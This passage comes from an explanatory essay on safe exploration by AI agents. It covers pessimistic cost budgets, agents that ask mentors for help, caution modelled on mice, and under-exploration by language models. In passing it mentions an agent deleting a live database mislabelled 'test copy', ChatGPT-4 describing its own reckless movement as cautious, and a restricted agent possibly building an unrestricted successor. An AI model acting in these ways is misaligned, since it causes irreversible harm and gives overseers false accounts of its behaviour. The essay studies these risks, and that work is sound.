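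The estimate covers taking the proposed action and then following the cautious policy. If the estimated total reaches a fixed budget, the agent skips the proposed action and follows the cautious policy.

Suppose the limit on harm is 10 units, the agent has already caused 4, and it expects an action to cause 3 more. An uncertainty penalty of 4 brings the total to 11, so the agent rejects the action and chooses a safer one. If later experience reduces the penalty to 2, the total falls to 9 and the agent can take the action. When it plans, the agent also adds a bonus for uncertainty to the expected reward, so the same uncertainty makes an action more attractive but also more likely to be ruled out as too harmful.

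Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled model car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car started with a policy from a simulator. After training, it earned about twice as much reward, and it stayed within its safety limit throughout. The pessimism seems essential. In simulated tasks reported in *ActSafe* (2024), a related algorithm explored without incurring any safety penalties, but a version without pessimism was unsafe while it learned.

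These methods work only if the agent already has somewhere safe to start. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) assumes a known safe set that can grow as the agent gathers data. The set may never include everything that is safe, because the agent can only learn from places it can visit safely. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, describe the end point as an equilibrium, where the safe zone and the agent's knowledge can no longer improve each other. Their algorithm reached this equilibrium on classic control tasks without breaking any safety constraints.

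SOOPER also needs error bounds that contain the truth, a measurable definition of harm, and a reset after each run. Its guarantee limits the expected total cost, which may not prevent a rare disaster. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a cost of 5,000 adds only 5 to the expected total, so it could fit within a budget of 10. Wendl and colleagues say stricter limits on particular states and learning without resets are still unsolved problems.

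### Asking a mentor

An agent that knows no safe set can let someone else choose the risky actions. Cohen and colleagues compare this to parenting, in which adults try to keep a child's mistakes recoverable, accepting the risk of a broken arm but not of a broken neck.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that considers its most probable models of the world, adding models until their combined probability reaches a set threshold. It then chooses the policy whose lowest expected value across those models is highest. If a familiar action is worth 0.6 in all of these models, the agent prefers it to a new action that is worth less than 0.6 in any one of them.

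| Model | Probability | Value of the new action |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.9 |
| B | 30% | 0.9 |
| C | 8% | 0 |
| D | 2% | 0 |

The new action is worth 0.81 on average. But an agent whose models must cover 95% of its beliefs includes model C, so it values the new action at 0 and sticks with the familiar one. An agent whose models must cover only 85% leaves out C and takes the new action.

Such an agent would learn little by itself, so it sometimes lets a mentor act. Cohen and Hutter prove that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less. If it is pessimistic enough, it will also probably never cause an event of a specified kind that has not happened before. The mentor still might cause one, so the mentor must be safe. The possibilities the agent considers must also include the true environment and the mentor's policy, and the necessary calculations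 are generally intractable.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell avoid those calculations by assuming that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Their agent mostly follows what it has learned about the mentor's policy, but asks for help when a situation is too different from those it has asked about. They also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. They prove that without this last assumption, an agent in the worst case must either keep asking for help at a steady rate or become almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

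Learning to act alone can still be slow. The table uses the growth rates in the proof, ignoring constants and logarithms, so it shows how the guarantee scales but doesn't predict an actual system's performance.

| Features describing each situation | Share of the first million steps spent asking | Time needed to halve the extra risk compared with the mentor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8 times as long |
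| 2 | 25% | 32 times as long |
| 10 | 72% | 2.1 million times as long |

That method is designed only to avoid catastrophe. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extended it to earning reward, and proved that an agent can approach its mentor's performance without resets, even when some mistakes are permanent.

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee, an agent that can ask a mentor for help, on a simulated 10 × 10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of containing a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee asked for help on about 7% of steps and earned more reward than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents. Cohen and colleagues caution that only Mentee's exploration is safe, since it could still enter a trap by mistake while pursuing reward.

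Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, propose an agent that resembles a neophobic animal. Its actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it treats a large negative reward as possible. After a run of good rewards, it has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. It hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted average reward falls to −1 or below.

If L is 999, for example, a 0.2% chance of receiving −999 forever is enough to trigger this, because even with a reward of 1 otherwise, the average would be

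0.998 × 1 + 0.002 × (−999) = −1

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent is never the first to cause any event that a short computer program could recognise. Each extra bit in the program doubles the L required. The agent also avoids harmless novelty, which could prevent it from achieving things its mentors can't. Its exact form is not computable, the agent needs safe mentors, and it might create a successor that lacks its restrictions.

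### Agents that move like mice

Another approach is to copy animals' caution directly. Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025), in *Of Mice and Machines*, studied eight thirsty mice that crossed an arena to reach water while a robot chased them. The robot blew a puff of air at any mouse it caught. The researchers trained an artificial agent in a simulation of the task, where it gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 point for a puff of air.

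The mice reached the goal without capture in 86% of runs and the agent in about 80%. But the mice often paused near the entrance and kept close to the walls, while the agent went almost straight to the goal.

Han and colleagues then made the agent more cautious. They multiplied the penalties in its remembered bad experiences by 200, and they lowered the value of situations where its estimates for different actions varied widely.

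| | Original agent | Cautious agent | Mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the places mice visited | 20.9% | 86.1% | – |
| Runs with an early pause | 0% | 32.4% | 27.7% |
| Average steps per run | 7.1 | 13.9 | 14.0 |

The overlap records whether the agent and the mice visited the same places, not how often they went there or whether the robot caught them, so it does not measure safety. The original agent had only a 20.9% overlap but was nearly as successful as the mice, so taking different routes did not make it much less safe in this arena. An agent that imitated the mice perfectly would still fail in about one run in seven.

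The original agent was not necessarily reckless by the standards of its task, either. If success earns 1 point and capture loses 1, an attempt is better than staying put whenever its chance of success is above 50%. If capture loses 200 points, the chance of success has to be above 99.5%. The larger penalty therefore changes the agent's objective as well as how it explores.

The penalty for varied estimates is also an imperfect measure of uncertainty. An agent might know that turning left leads to water and turning right leads to the robot. Its estimates would differ greatly even though it had nothing left to learn. The penalty can usefully make an agent avoid places where a wrong move would have bad consequences, but it does not identify the places the agent knows too little about.

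### Exploration by language models

Language models choose actions by producing text, so how much they explore may depend on how someone describes the options. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, found that giving options meaningful names made language models explore less. This improved their results when the names matched the rewards, but severely worsened them when the names were misleading. An agent that trusts labels could be dangerous even if it doesn't explore. For example, it might delete real records without checking because someone had labelled a live database "test copy".

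Earlier experiments also found too little exploration. Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues' *CogBench* (2024) found that most of the well-known models it compared scored higher than people on the Horizon Task but explored very little. In the balloon game, models tended either to take no risks or to risk everything. The researchers set each model to answer deterministically, which may have reduced random exploration.

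In *Failing to Explore* (2026), simple search strategies outperformed language models on several interactive tasks. One small model often found a fairly good solution early, then spent most of its remaining attempts searching nearby. Han and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 control a simulated mouse. The mouse entered the arena without pausing, although ChatGPT-4 described the movement as cautious in its written reasoning.

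Several of these models are old or small, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. But the experiments show that an agent can explore little without being cautious, and that its description of its own behaviour can be wrong. An uncertainty bonus might help such an agent notice that a label is misleading, if it can check the label safely.

### What machines lack and what they can do better

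A capable machine could create a hazard that has never existed before, such as a new chemical or a software change that spreads through a network. Fears copied from mice or people can fail even against a new predator, and they would not protect against such a hazard. A general aversion to novelty might protect against it, but would also block many useful discoveries.

Copies of a machine can share a flaw, much as members of a lineage can go through the same bad year. Suppose 10,000 machines each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal error in a new situation. If their errors are independent, one machine fails on average, and the others can learn from its failure. If they all run the same policy and meet the same situation, there may instead be a 1 in 10,000 chance that they all fail.

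A machine's exploration may also harm others. An animal that eats a poisonous mushroom usually suffers for its own mistake, so selection can discourage the behaviour that led to it. A machine could injure people or destroy their data and continue to operate. Counting surviving machines would miss this harm, and an algorithm that protects only the machine would not account for it. Harm to others adds to the possible loss, so it lowers the acceptable hazard, as an animal's existing assets do.

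Unlike animals, machines can also make fatal mistakes in simulation before acting in the real world, as the model car's starting policy did. But a simulator protects against a danger only if its designers included that danger or left enough room for error. The theory behind SOOPER assumes a known limit on how much the simulator differs from reality.

Engineers can also restore a machine from a backup. *Learning to Undo* (2025) proposes agents that can reverse poor decisions, in addition to methods that try to prevent irreversible ones. If everything an agent changes can be restored, as in an isolated copy of a computer system, an optimistic agent's mistakes are temporary and the usual guarantees are more relevant. But restoring the agent doesn't undo harm in the outside world, such as a leaked password or an injured person.

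Machines can leave detailed records even when they fail, so engineers, unlike a rat in its nest, can count every failed run and give the results to every other copy of the machine. If 1,000 independent trials under the same conditions produce no disasters, engineers can be 95% confident that the hazard is below 0.3% per trial. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a disaster. Ten thousand copies could run 300 each, but this approach works only if a disaster in one trial would do limited damage and the tests include the conditions the machines will later face.
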